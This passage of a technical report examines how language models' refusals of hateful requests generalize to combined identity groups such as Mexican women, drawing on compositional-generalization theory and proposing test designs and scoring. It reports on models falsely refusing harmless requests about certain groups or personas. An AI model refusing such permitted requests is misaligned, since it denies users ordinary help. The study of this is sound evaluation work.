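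These rules are hard to tell apart when a model refuses nearly everything. With a baseline refusal rate of 95%, the sum, maximum and average all predict between 98% and 100%. The maximum and average also give the same prediction when both groups have the same effect, so pairs of groups with very different refusal rates are more informative. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) includes such pairs, for example Mexican men, among its 24 combined groups.

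Researchers already use sums of log-odds to describe refusals, though often without checking that the sum fits. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) studied false refusals by models told to adopt a persona, and fitted separate terms for the persona, task, wording and model. A Black persona added 2.62 to the log-odds of refusal, which multiplies the odds by about 14, while a male persona added 0.06. The analysis had no interaction terms, so it assumed that a persona has the same effect in every task.

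*The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) modelled refusals by Claude and ChatGPT as a sum of effects for the relationship and the behaviour in a request, then tested whether adding 12 interaction terms improved the fit. The improvement was not significant for either model (p = 0.59 and 0.51). This is only weak evidence that the effects simply add, because the estimates were very imprecise. For one relationship, the 95% confidence interval for the increase in Claude's odds of refusal ran from a factor of 5 to a factor of 275, so the test could easily have missed a sizeable interaction.

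### Matching the rules to patterns of harm

Crenshaw's four patterns of discrimination can be stated in these terms. If a model gives Black women less protection only because they are women, or only because they are Black, the sum rule holds and one of the two effects is zero. If it does so for both reasons separately, the sum rule holds and both effects are negative. If it gives less protection specifically to Black women, both separate effects are zero and the whole shortfall is an interaction. The maximum and the average match none of the patterns, since neither can put Black women below both white women and Black men. They are guesses about how a model works and need not describe how people discriminate.

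The pattern a tester sees depends on the choice of scale. In the earlier invented rates for harm on both counts, each attribute lowered a 90% refusal rate by 20 percentage points, which left 50% for Black women. The two effects add exactly in percentage points. On the log-odds scale, a drop from 90% to 70% is 1.35, and two such drops would give 38%. The 50% rate is higher than this additive prediction, so it counts as a positive interaction of 0.5 in log-odds. Both calculations are legitimate, so anyone who reports an interaction has to say which scale they used.

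A combined group can also have a lower refusal rate than both of its parts without any interaction. If the rate for Black women were 38%, it would be far below the rates for white women and Black men, yet adding the separate effects of race and gender would fully explain it. The model would still fail the standard set out earlier, but better protection for women and for Black people generally could fix that.

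Audits of language models often overlook this. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) built 150 artificial datasets that contained no interactions and applied the usual criterion, which flags a combined group when it fares worse than each attribute alone. It wrongly flagged an average of 66 of the 738 combined groups in each dataset. Their own method, which measures the distance from an additive prediction, wrongly flagged an average of 0.09. They then had 13 open models fill in questionnaires about 10,000 invented Indian personas. On average, 3.0% of the combined groups differed detectably from the additive prediction, and the largest differences in every model involved gender identity combined with sexual orientation. The models were attributing feelings and traits to people, not refusing requests, so the 3.0% is weak evidence of how common interactions are in refusals,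 but the usual criterion's false alarms are a problem for any outcome.

Yes-or-no answers can also make additive effects look like interactions. *HInter* (Souani, Soremekun and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 older models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and BERT, by changing words for race, gender or body type and checking whether the model's answer changed. In 16.6% of the cases where changing two attributes altered the answer, changing either one alone did not. This can happen without any interaction between the attributes. Suppose a model refuses whenever its log-odds of refusing are above zero. They start at 1.0, and each attribute subtracts 0.6. Either attribute alone leaves them at 0.4, so the model still refuses, but both together lower them to −0.2, so it complies.

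### The kernel theory

Is there any reason to expect one of these rules from a trained network? Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, derive the sum rule for a simplified class of networks called kernel models. A kernel model first turns each input into a long list of numbers, its representation, by a procedure that never changes. Training adjusts only the weights that turn this list into a final score. The score for a new input x can then be written as

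f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + …

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the training examples, K measures how similar two representations are, and each a is a number that training assigns to one example. In other words, the model scores a new request by its resemblance to old ones.

The theory assumes that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. If the components are nationality and gender, "Mexican women" is equally similar to "Mexican men" and "white women", and less similar to "white men". The similarity K is κ₂ when two inputs share both components, κ₁ when they share one and κ₀ when they share neither.

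Now suppose that "Mexican women" is a held-out combination, meaning that training included Mexicans and women but never the two together. Every training example contributes at least κ₀ times its number a, which adds up to a constant. Examples about Mexican men contribute an extra κ₁ − κ₀ each, and the total of these extras depends only on the word "Mexican". Examples about white women contribute an extra that depends only on "women". Nothing else enters the calculation. If we fold the constant into one of the terms, the score is

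f(x) = f₁(Mexican) + f₂(women)

If training had included Mexican women, that example would share both components with the new request. Its similarity to the request would exceed what the two single extras account for by κ₂ − 2κ₁ + κ₀, and this excess would give the pair its own term, f₁₂(Mexican, women). Training can set f₁₂ to whatever value fits the example, so a kernel model can learn any response to a combination in its training data. For an unseen combination, no training example shares both components, so training cannot set f₁₂.

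With three or more attributes, the model can also use any smaller combinations that appeared in training. The score for a request about Sikh Mexican women could include a term for Mexican women if the training examples included them. Lippl and Stachenfeld call the general result conjunction-wise additivity. If we read the score as the log-odds of refusal, conjunction-wise additivity is the same as the sum rule for any pair of groups that appeared only separately in training.

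### Memorization leak and shortcut bias

The theorem gives the form of the answer but doesn't guarantee that f₁ and f₂ have the right values. Lippl and Stachenfeld identify two ways training can produce wrong values.

They call one of these a memorization leak. When a model learns a combination in its training data, it can attribute the correct response to the two components, to the pair, or to a mixture. Ordinary training finds the smallest weights that fit, which usually means a mixture. Whatever the pair term absorbs is then missing from f₁ and f₂ when the model meets a new combination. For a task in which the model has to add two hidden numbers, its answer on unseen pairs is the true sum multiplied by

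m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

Here S is the share of the representation that encodes each single component. If the representation encodes nothing about pairs, S is 0.5 and m is exactly 1. p is the number of values that training combines with all the others.

Refusal training on one group at a time resembles the worst case, p = 1, because "not mentioned", if we treat it as a value of each attribute, is the only value that appears with every nationality and both genders. With S at 0.4, m is 0.67. If the log-odds of refusal shrank by the same factor, the prediction for Mexican women would fall from 2.5 to 1.67, and the refusal rate from 92% to 84%. With p = 4, the refusal rate would be 90%. These figures only illustrate the size of the problem, because the formula assumes that the hidden numbers average zero, and effects on refusal may not.

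*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) proves that if a vision model's representation is a sum of one part for each attribute, two combinations per attribute value are enough to learn to recognise the attributes in all the other combinations. For ten nationalities and ten religions, that would mean training on 20 combinations to cover the remaining 80.

The other failure, shortcut bias, occurs when an irrelevant feature happens to predict the right answer in the training data. Suppose a model learns to refuse insults about Mexicans, to write poems about Mexicans and to write poems about Sikhs. The correct rule is to refuse insults. But a model that refused everything about Mexicans and nothing about Sikhs would get two of the three right, and could memorise the poems about Mexicans as an exception. Kernel training partly adopts this shortcut because doing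 so keeps the weights small.

Lippl and Stachenfeld analyze this exact arrangement. If the correct response has a strength of 1 on the training examples, its strength on the unseen case, an insult about Sikhs, is 2S² / (1 − 2S²). This is 1 when S is 0.5, but only 0.47 when S is 0.4 and 0.22 when S is 0.3. The model would still refuse at these lower strengths, but a slightly more persuasive request could get it to comply. Invariance fails here even though the insult is the same, because Sikhs appeared in training only in harmless requests.

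Stronger shortcuts in the training data hurt generalization more. In a task with three components, one component, the context, determined which of the other two mattered. When the context alone predicted two-thirds of the training answers, kernel models got either all the held-out combinations right or all of them wrong, depending on how strongly they represented pairs of components.

### Tests on deep networks

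Deep networks adjust their representations as they learn, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. Lippl and Stachenfeld tested whether the theorem still held approximately. They trained convolutional networks on pairs of handwritten digits, and residual networks and vision transformers on pairs of small photographs. Each category of image stood for a number from −4 to 4, and the network had to output the sum of the pair's two numbers. The convolutional networks had 20,000 training examples and the others had 40,000. The researchers repeated each experiment with ten random assignments of categories to numbers.

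On held-out pairs, all three kinds of network gave answers that rose in line with the true sum but were too close to zero, as expected from the memorization leak. The convolutional networks' answers generally improved when training covered more combinations. They also improved when the two digits were further apart in the image, which made the networks represent them more separately.

In the task with a context, a sum of terms for components and trained pairs generally explained over 95% of the variation in the convolutional networks' responses, though less when the digits were close together. All three kinds of network did better than chance on the easier versions, but worse than chance when the context predicted two-thirds of the training answers. Networks that had failed to learn would have scored at chance, so these had evidently learned the shortcut of answering from the context.

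The exact formulas were less accurate. The convolutional networks' representations changed substantially during training, and the amount of shrinkage did not match the predictions. Lippl and Stachenfeld also examined 1,800 existing models trained on images of simple shapes. These models' responses were roughly additive on average, but a higher S was not associated with smaller errors. The sum rule therefore has better support than any specific prediction of how far a model will fall short of it.

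### Harm that exists only in the combination

Suppose a model has learned to repeat a remark about white men, white women and Black men because it is harmless when said about them. The same remark is a demeaning stereotype about Black women, but no training example shows this. If the model refuses each of the three harmless versions 5% of the time, the additive prediction for Black women is also 5%. More examples about the other three groups would only reinforce this wrong prediction. An additive model can extend refusals to a new combination when the effects of race and gender add, but it can't infer a harm that neither indicates alone.

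This limits what the model can infer, but not always what it can represent. A model that adds a score for each identity and refuses above a threshold can single out one combination. If "Black" and "women" each add 1 and the threshold is 1.5, it will refuse only for Black women. Lippl and Stachenfeld therefore count "and" and "or" among the operations that an additive model can handle. But training on three harmless examples does not favor those values.

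Adding a score for the group to a score for the trait can't reproduce some patterns. Suppose trait 1 is a stereotype about group A and trait 2 is a stereotype about group B, while the reverse pairings are innocuous. The model should score A1 and B2 high, and A2 and B1 low. But A1 and B2 together have the same total as A2 and B1, because each set includes both groups and both traits once. The two harmful pairings therefore can't both score higher than either innocuous one. Many stereotypes follow this pattern, because the match between trait and group makes the remark harmful. A purely additive model would have to learn each match from an example.

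### What changes in large language models

Unlike kernel models, large language models can learn new features and are pretrained on text that contains many combinations, which could help here.

Networks that learn features can overcome the limit on sums. Lippl and Stachenfeld tested whether small networks could infer that A and C belong together after learning that A goes with B and B with C. Networks whose features barely changed during training failed on new pairs, as the theory predicts. When the same kind of network started from very small weights, it developed shared features for matching items and got the new pairs right, but its training had included many other matches. Refusal training that consists almost entirely of generic insults would give a model few examples from which to learn what a matching stereotype is.

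How much the features change depends on the fine-tuning. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning only sometimes behaves like a kernel model, and that developers can bring it closer to kernel behaviour by penalising movement away from the original weights. The theory therefore probably describes light refusal training better than training that reshapes the whole model.

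In *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, Cheng and Lippl (2026) extended the theory to rules with exceptions and tested it on language models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 4 billion on questions about which of two sports teams, or two poker hands, would win. The nine items were ranked by strength, and the training data compared only neighbours in the ranking. The models ordered the other pairs well. The researchers then added one exception, in which the sixth item beat the fourth.

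In the theory, the model gives each item a rank and judges unseen pairs by comparing ranks. For trained pairs, it also adds a memorised term. Because the model is biased towards small weights, the memorised term doesn't account for the whole exception, and the ranks of other items shift too. The language models behaved much as predicted. They did better than chance on pairs on the same side of the exception, but were inconsistent on pairs on opposite sides, and some were systematically wrong. If refusals work similarly, teaching a model that a remark is hateful only about Black women could also change its answers about Black men and white women. This would need testing, because the models were small and ranking teams is very different from judging insults.

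Transformers can also reach invariance by learning which inputs are interchangeable. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on invented tasks. The models learned to swap two pieces of input that had produced the same results in shared contexts, and did so more reliably when there were more such contexts. Where no chain of swaps connected a new input to the training data, accuracy stayed at chance, about 2%. A model that has refused the same ten insults about Sikhs and about Mexicans might therefore treat the two names as interchangeable, and refuse an eleventh insult about one group after seeing it only about the other. This would work well for generic abuse without requiring any concept of harm. It would mislead the model about stereotypes, where the groups are not interchangeable,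 and would help least with rarely mentioned combinations.

Pretraining could supply the missing pair term, because the data probably includes criticism of well-known stereotypes about Black women. But recognising that a remark is hateful does not guarantee refusal, as the Qwen model described earlier shows. It is also unclear how well models use two identities at once.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, asked eight models to answer American opinion surveys as members of various groups and compared the answters with those of real respondents. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Real people's opinions were close to additive, meaning that a group defined by two attributes differed from the average by about the sum of the differences for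 each attribute alone. The models mostly kept one identity and neglected the other. A single identity explained their errors better than the sum did in 75–81% of cases, compared with about 40% for simulated additive data. The figure was 79% for GPT-5.5 and 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, so newer models were no better.

Simulating opinions differs from refusing requests, but the result suggests an alternative to the four rules, in which the model responds to one group and largely ignores the other. This differs from the maximum rule because the models chose the identity that mattered more only slightly more often than chance. They relied too much on gender and too little on race and religion. For the joke about Mexican women, such a model would refuse either 82% or 73% of the time, and a tester could not assume the higher figure.

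These results seem to conflict with those of Rahul and colleagues, who found that the sum of the separate effects fitted nearly all combined groups. The difference may come from how each study measured those effects. Every persona in the Indian study had all six attributes, so if religion had little influence on a model's output whenever gender was present, its measured effect would be small and the sum would still fit. Rennard and Xypolopoulos first measured each identity on its own. A refusal rate for "Mexicans" from requests that mention only nationality may therefore overstate how much the word affects refusals when it appears with "women". Rates for white women and Mexican men, who also have two stated attributes, should give a better prediction for Mexican women.

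## Designing a test with held-out combinations

Since 2017, researchers studying systematic generalization have tested models on combinations that they kept out of the training data. Their method suits refusals fairly well, but some of their early results depended on details of test design that are easy to get wrong again.

### How SCAN, COGS and CFQ split their data

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 short commands that a network has to translate into actions. For example, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. The commands use only 13 different words, so the difficulty is in how the words are combined.

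After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network translated 99.8% of the rest correctly. Training on a random 4% was enough to get about 93% right. Lake and Baroni then held out combinations systematically. The training data contained "jump" only by itself, while other verbs appeared in every combination, such as "run twice" and "walk around left". The best network got 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right. Adding eight different commands that combined "jump" with other words raised this to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%.

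The same experiment with "turn left" gave a different result, 90.3%. The network had again seen the command only by itself, but the action LTURN also appeared in the answers to commands like "walk left", so the training data showed how to combine it. Similarly, someone who removes "Mexican women" from the training data but leaves in "Mexican mothers" could still be showing the model how to combine the two identities.

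In COGS (Kim and Linzen, 2020), a network must convert each English sentence into a logical formula for its meaning. The training data includes "A hedgehog ate the cake" but no sentence where a hedgehog is the object of a verb, as in the test sentence "The baby liked the hedgehog". The test covers 21 kinds of gap, with 1,000 sentences for each. The networks mostly could not handle new sentence structures at all, but did better when a familiar word appeared in a familiar structure for the first time. Scores had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 percentage points across training runs that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the examples, so a single run is weak evidence about a training method.

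CFQ is a set of 239,357 questions, mostly about films, that a network has to turn into database queries. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, wanted a general rule for splitting data, in place of choosing one word to hold out. They distinguish atoms, the basic parts, from compounds, the ways of combining them. A network might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then face "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" The atoms should be equally common in training and test, and the compounds as different as possible. To measure both, they calculate

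divergence = 1 − Σ pₖ^α · qₖ^(1−α)

where pₖ is the share of item k in the training data and qₖ its share in the test. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have nothing in common. They set α to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. The lower value makes the measure depend mainly on whether a compound appears in training at all, and less on how often.

If the refusal training data covers Mexican men and Swedish women equally, and the test covers Mexican women and Swedish men equally, each group is as common in one set as in the other, so the atom divergence is 0. The sets share no combination, so the compound divergence is 1. Real data rarely divides this evenly. For an existing collection of requests, *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) describes a simpler method, which is to make sure every atom appears at least once in training,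 then swap examples between the two sets as long as this increases the compound divergence.

The main scores, all from networks that researchers trained from scratch, were:

| Test | Networks | Ordinary test items | Held-out combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | Recurrent networks | 99.8% | 1.2% |
| COGS | LSTMs and a transformer | 96–99% | 16–35% |
| CFQ | LSTM and two transformers | 97.4–98.5% | 14.9–18.9% |

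An LSTM is a type of recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and was standard before transformers. In all three tests, a random split would have suggested that the networks had learned to combine words. Splitting a list of hostile requests at random would be misleading in the same way, because nearly every combination in the test would also be in training.

### What changed after these tests

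These scores are now mostly of historical interest. Lake and Baroni's 2023 meta-learning network had an error rate of 0.22% on the "jump" commands, compared with 99.27% for the same kind of transformer with ordinary training. Its error rate on COGS items with familiar structures was 0.87%. But it still got every item wrong when SCAN required longer outputs than in training, or when COGS required a new sentence structure.

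Large pretrained models then did well without special training. *Least-to-most* prompting gives a model worked examples of breaking a problem into smaller ones and solving them in order. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) used 8 examples of splitting commands and 14 of translating them, and OpenAI's code-davinci-002 reached 99.7% on SCAN. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) extended the method and reached 99.2% on COGS with the same model. According to *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of the field, such results resemble meta-learning. Ordinary training may not itself generalize to new combinations, but it can produce a model that combines whatever is in its prompt. The prompt is therefore part of the test's design. If a tester includes sample refusals, the model can copy their pattern, and the result no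 longer shows what the model learned from refusal training.

Some of the early failures were also partly artefacts of the scoring. COGS accepts an answer only if the formula is written in one particular way, and *ReCOGS* (2023) found that three incidental details of this notation greatly affected scores. A refusal test that recognises only certain phrases has the same weakness.

Success on a held-out combination can also be an artefact if training included a different combination with the same overall effect. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) showed this with sequences of simple functions, such as sorting the letters of a string or keeping only its vowels. Small GPT-2-type models that gave only final answers scored 4% when none of the test sequences had an equivalent sequence in training, and 70% when all of them did. A larger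 model, Llama 3 8B, showed a similar pattern when predicting the output of computer programs. Fine-tuning helped substantially if the examples included other programs that did the same job, and only minimally if they did not. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that a combination should count as unseen only if it requires a new overall mapping from inputs to outputs.

This is awkward for refusals, which have very few possible outcomes. A model that declines any insult mentioning women can decline one about Mexican women without combining what it learned about each group. A stricter test needs remarks that are demeaning only when said about the combined group, like the stereotypes discussed earlier.

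In *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) make a related argument that most tests use parts that hardly affect one another, and often state in the input exactly what the model has to do. Their task, TranSGrid, requires a model to find a series of moves that turns one grid of digits into another. The moves shift whole rows and columns or rotate small blocks, so one move can undo or hide another. The largest of the seven transformers they trained, with 88 million parameters, solved 79.6% of ordinary held-out problems but only 55.3% of those with many interactions between moves, and 15.8% of the hardest third. Its score rose to 78.4% when Qi and colleagues changed the easier problems so that the moves affected separate parts of the grid, and to 65.3% when they instead supplied every move but the last.

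Generic insults are like the moves that don't interact, since each group's name can be understood on its own, while stereotypes about a combined group are like the moves that do. The second criticism also applies, because a request that openly calls for an insult is easier to recognise than one where the model has to work out that the answer would demean someone. A test therefore needs both kinds of request.

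### SAGE-Eval, the closest safety counterpart

SAGE-Eval tests whether models apply a safety rule in all the situations it covers. In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen, Guy Davidson and Brenden Lake collected 104 safety facts from reputable health, safety and regulatory organizations. They turned each fact into everyday questions in which the user seems unaware of the danger, then varied them systematically. In one question, a parent packing melon balls for a 10-month-old's lunch asks what else to include. A good answer first warns that melon balls are a choking hazard.

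*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 11,297 prompts in seven domains, or about 109 per fact. Language models vote on whether each answer passes. In the original scoring, a model passes a fact only if it passes every prompt about it. By this standard, the best model in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 58% of the facts. More capable models and models trained with more compute were only slightly more likely to do well.

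Under this rule, a model that passed each prompt 99% of the time, with independent failures, would pass all 109 prompts for only 33% of the facts. Real failures tend to cluster on certain facts, so the score would usually be higher, but it will still fall as testers add prompts. SAGE-Eval therefore also has a safety curve, S(τ), which is the share of facts with a pass rate of at least τ. For three facts with pass rates of 100%, 95% and 60%, S(1) is 1/3, S(0.9) is 2/3 and S(0.5) is 1. The average height of the curve summarises performance in one number and is much less sensitive to a single bad answer than S(1).

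Han and colleagues used SAGE-Eval to compare ways of training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and gpt-oss-20b, a comparison that a later section covers. They trained on some domains and tested on others, so a model could not do well just by remembering which facts belong to a domain such as medicine. They also describe Safe-SAGE-Eval, a matching set of harmless prompts from the same domains, for catching models that have merely learned to refuse.

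A refusal test can reuse most of SAGE-Eval's design, replacing the fact with a combined group. In the strict sense, a model then protects Mexican women only if it declines every hostile request about them. An average over all requests could hide a group for which the model fails a third of the time, but the curve would show it. The main difference is that SAGE-Eval's users mean no harm and need a warning, while users in a refusal test are asking for something harmful.

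### Writing the requests

The first step is to choose which attributes and groups to include. For the reasons given earlier, the groups should include majority groups, such as white men, and groups that the model protects to different degrees.

The simplest unit is a square of four targets, for example Mexican women, Mexican men, Swedish women and Swedish men. All four requests use the same template, a fixed text with a gap for the group's name. Each target has two stated attributes, here nationality and gender, so the length of the description does not confound the comparison between groups.

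Small differences in wording can still spoil the comparison. English normally puts nationality before gender, so "Mexican" would always come before "women". In Pruthi and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell steadily as functions appeared in different positions from those in training. Half of the templates could therefore reverse the order by using "women from Mexico". Some names also have other meanings or hostile associations. A tester should read every completed request, because a template that sounds natural for one group may be ungrammatical or absurd for another. The framing should stay fixed, because if the combination and the framing are both new, the tester can't tell which caused a failure.

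Generic and combination-specific content need separate templates and separate scores. If an insult is generic, the model should decline all four requests in a square. If it draws on a stereotype about one target, it may be right for the model to comply with the other three requests. People who know the stereotypes, ideally including members of the group, should decide which set each remark belongs in. Several of them can rate the same remark for all four targets without seeing the model's answers. If they find it demeaning to all four targets, it belongs with the generic content.

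A single average for generic and specific requests would hide how a model handles the specific ones, which are more difficult. If a test has nine generic requests for each specific one, a model that declines 98% of the generic requests and 50% of the specific ones has an overall refusal rate of 93%.

Each hostile request also needs a harmless twin with the same target and similar wording:

| | Hostile request | Harmless twin |
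|---|---|---|
| Generic | A joke that demeans the group | A joke for a birthday card to a member of the group |
| Combination-specific | A post that presents the stereotype as true | A post that explains why the stereotype is false |

The second row is the harder test because both requests contain the group's name and the stereotype. A model that refuses whenever the name or the stereotype appears will refuse the twin too. Twins should also match in length and tone, or a model could use those differences, rather than harmfulness, to tell them apart.

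Testers who also control the training data can choose which combinations to hold out. *COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2026) uses three designs in a visual task where models apply transformations to shapes on a grid. The last three rows below adapt these designs to groups. The first of the three is closest to ordinary refusal training.

| In training | In the test |
|---|---|
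| Single groups | Pairs |
| Single groups and some pairs | Other pairs |
| Some pairs only | Other pairs |
| Single groups and some pairs | Triples |

They repeated each design with five different sets of transformations, because some sets might be easier than others. Their models, each with about a million parameters, did well on familiar combinations and consistently failed on new ones.

The second design could use, for example, five genders and ten religions, which give 50 pairs. Forty of these can go into training and the other ten into the test. If the test includes every religion once and every gender twice, the training set includes every religion four times and every gender eight times, so each set represents all religions equally and all genders equally. Training five models, each with a different ten pairs held out, lets every pair be tested once.

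### Choosing among thousands of combinations

Suppose a tester wants to cover 5 genders, 5 sexual orientations, 10 religions and 21 nationalities. That is only 41 groups. The number of pairs is the sum of the products for each two attributes:

5×5 + 5×10 + 5×21 + 5×10 + 5×21 + 10×21 = 545

Triples follow in the same way:

5×5×10 + 5×5×21 + 5×10×21 + 5×10×21 = 2,875

With 20 hostile templates and 20 harmless twins, the test grows as follows:

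| Attributes named | Targets | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 1,640 |
| 2 | 545 | 21,800 |
| 3 | 2,875 | 115,000 |
| 4 | 5,250 | 210,000 |

These are upper limits, because a few combinations, such as lesbian men, make little sense to most people. Testers can send a model 21,800 generic requests, but they have to be selective when writing specific content. Covering all 545 pairs that way isn't feasible, because each stereotype needs research and checking many answers by hand is slow.

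A random sample gives a fair estimate of the average refusal rate across all pairs, but it is poor at finding rare failures. If the model fails badly on ten of the 545 pairs, a random sample of 30 will miss all ten 56% of the time. It may also omit some groups.

**A balanced sample** fixes the second problem. A tester could pair every nationality with two religions, which takes 42 of the 210 pairs and can include each religion at least four times. This works well for estimating each group's separate effect, but it will miss any interaction in the four-fifths of pairs left out.

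**A covering set** includes several pairs in each target. A person with all four attributes belongs to six pairs, and 210 carefully chosen targets of this kind can cover all 545 pairs. The number cannot be lower, because there are 210 pairs of nationality and religion alone. Software testers use the same method to check combinations of settings, but it works less well here. When a model fails, we can't tell which of the six pairs caused the failure. A model that attends to one identity and neglects the others, as Rennard and Xypolopoulos observed in opinion surveys, might also never react to the pair that would have caused a failure. Requests about people with four stated attributes also sound odd, and few real users would write them.

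**A list of known risks** draws on documented stereotypes and hate. It is the only one of these methods that can supply content specific to a combination, and it focuses effort on groups that people actually attack. But researchers have documented some groups much better than others, so the list will reflect what they have studied and the languages they read. Developers are also most likely to have covered well-known stereotypes in training, which makes those stereotypes weak tests of generalization.

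A test of combinations is meant to find pairs that fail even though each group looks safe on its own. Measuring the 41 single groups and testing only the pairs with the lowest predicted refusal rates would save effort, but it would miss these pairs and instead find those that do badly because both groups do badly.

A reasonable compromise is to use both a balanced sample with generic content and a list of known risks with specific content, and to report their results separately. The balanced sample supports conclusions about pairs in general, but the list supports conclusions only about the pairs on it. If the list's results were added to the average, the average would depend on how many difficult cases the tester included.

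### When nobody outside knows the training data

Someone testing a commercial model does not control its training data. Developers rarely publish their refusal examples, so an outsider cannot know whether "Mexican women" was among them. Pruthi and colleagues point out that a pretrained model may therefore perform well either because it generalizes or because it has already seen the test combinations. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues cite the secrecy of training data as a reason to train small models instead.

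A school that wants to know whether a chatbot will insult Mexican women can test this directly, whatever the training data contained. But if the developer trained on the tested combinations, perhaps because an earlier version of the test was public, success on them gives little support for predicting success on others. Keeping part of the test private reduces this risk for later models. For combinations that may already be in the training data, a tester can use four substitutes for a true hold-out, though none is very good on its own.

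The easiest way to estimate which pairs of identities a model hasn't seen is to count how often each pair occurs in a large open collection of web pages and treat the rarest as probably unseen. This works fairly well for pretraining data but poorly for refusal training data, because a developer can fill a template with every pair from a list of identities in a few minutes, and the rarest pair would then appear as often as the most common. Results for rare pairs are also hard to interpret. If a model complies more often with requests about them, the cause may be a lack of refusal examples, or the training data may have contained less about the people concerned and the insults used against them.

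Invented groups avoid this uncertainty, because no developer can have trained on a nationality that the tester has just made up. Lake and Baroni did something similar in a small translation experiment. They added the sentence "I am daxy" to the training data 1,000 times, with an invented French equivalent, and then tested the word in eight new phrases. The network translated one correctly. The method is flawed for testing refusals because an invented group has no members to harm. A model that writes a joke about the group may have correctly judged that it is fictional. Invented groups also have no existing stereotypes, so the method works only for generic content. If the request combines the invented nationality with "women", the model may refuse because of the familiar word alone. Comparing it with the same request about men from the invented country would help to show whether it did.

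If an open model's training data is documented, a tester can check directly which pairs appear in it. Olmo 3's roughly 110,000 supervised safety examples are few enough to search for all 545 pairs. The tester can then group the pairs by whether they appear never, rarely or often, and compare refusal rates. The search has to include synonyms, translations and descriptions that imply a group without naming it, or the tester will repeat the "turn left" mistake. Even with a perfect search, this would not be an experiment, because the developers did not choose the pairs at random. They probably included those that attract the most abuse, so a difference in refusal rates could come from that choice rather than from the presence of the examples. The results also may not hold for a commercial model with different training.

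The remaining option is to train a model. This takes less work than it sounds, since the fine-tuning studies described earlier used only 256 and 800 harmful examples. The tester trains one copy of an open base model with refusals for a certain pair and another without them, keeping everything else the same. Any consistent difference between the copies must then come from those refusals. Each version needs several training runs, given how much Kim and Linzen's scores varied. The tester should also test the original base model, as Pruthi and colleagues did with Llama 3 8B to check their assumption that it had not already learned the task during pretraining.

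Training a model gives the strongest evidence about generalization but the weakest about any particular product. A small model trained on a few hundred refusals may fail on new combinations where a large one trained on a hundred thousand would succeed. The number of different combinations in training matters as well as the number of examples. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, vision models lost 27–95% of their accuracy on unseen combinations. Adding more data of the same kind was not enough to fix this, though more diverse data helped. So if a model trained on only a few pairs fails, the tester has learned little about what broader training would do.

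The substitutes have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to use at least two with the same templates. If Olmo 3 rarely refuses requests about a pair absent from its safety data, and the tester's own model refuses them only when its training includes that pair, missing examples are a likely cause. If a commercial model also fails on the pair, there is reason to suspect the same cause, but only its developer can check.

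## Scoring the test: false refusals and small samples

A model that refuses every request naming a group would get a perfect score on hostile requests. It would also refuse harmless versions of those requests, so testers have to score those too. Brito and colleagues used hateful requests without harmless versions, so a high defence rate in their study could partly reflect refusals triggered by a group's name.

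### Combining two kinds of error

Signal detection theory gives a way to combine the two scores. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes its basic model, an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold. For refusals, the signal is harm and the report is a refusal. The measure d′ ("d prime") is the distance between harmful and harmless requests on the model's scale of evidence, in units of their spread:

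d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and F is the share of harmless ones. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2.

Suppose a model refuses harmful requests about two groups equally often, but is much more likely to refuse harmless requests about group B:

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ |
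|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 5% | 1.28 + 1.64 = 2.9 |
| Group B | 90% | 30% | 1.28 + 0.52 = 1.8 |

The model is worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones when they are about group B. If it were only more cautious about group B, with the same d′ as for group A, it would refuse about 99% of the harmful requests at this high a rate of false refusals. A model that refused everything would have a d′ of 0.

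A companion measure, the criterion, is −½[z(H) + z(F)]. A lower value means that the model is more willing to refuse, whatever the request. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, calculated both measures for 13 models while varying the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to the model. All 13 had a lower criterion when the prompt stressed refusing (0.30 on average) than when it stressed answering (0.55). Average d′ changed proportionally much less, from 2.25 with prompts that stressed evidence to 2.46 with prompts that stressed answering. A developer who responds to a poor score by telling the model to be careful will probably get more refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

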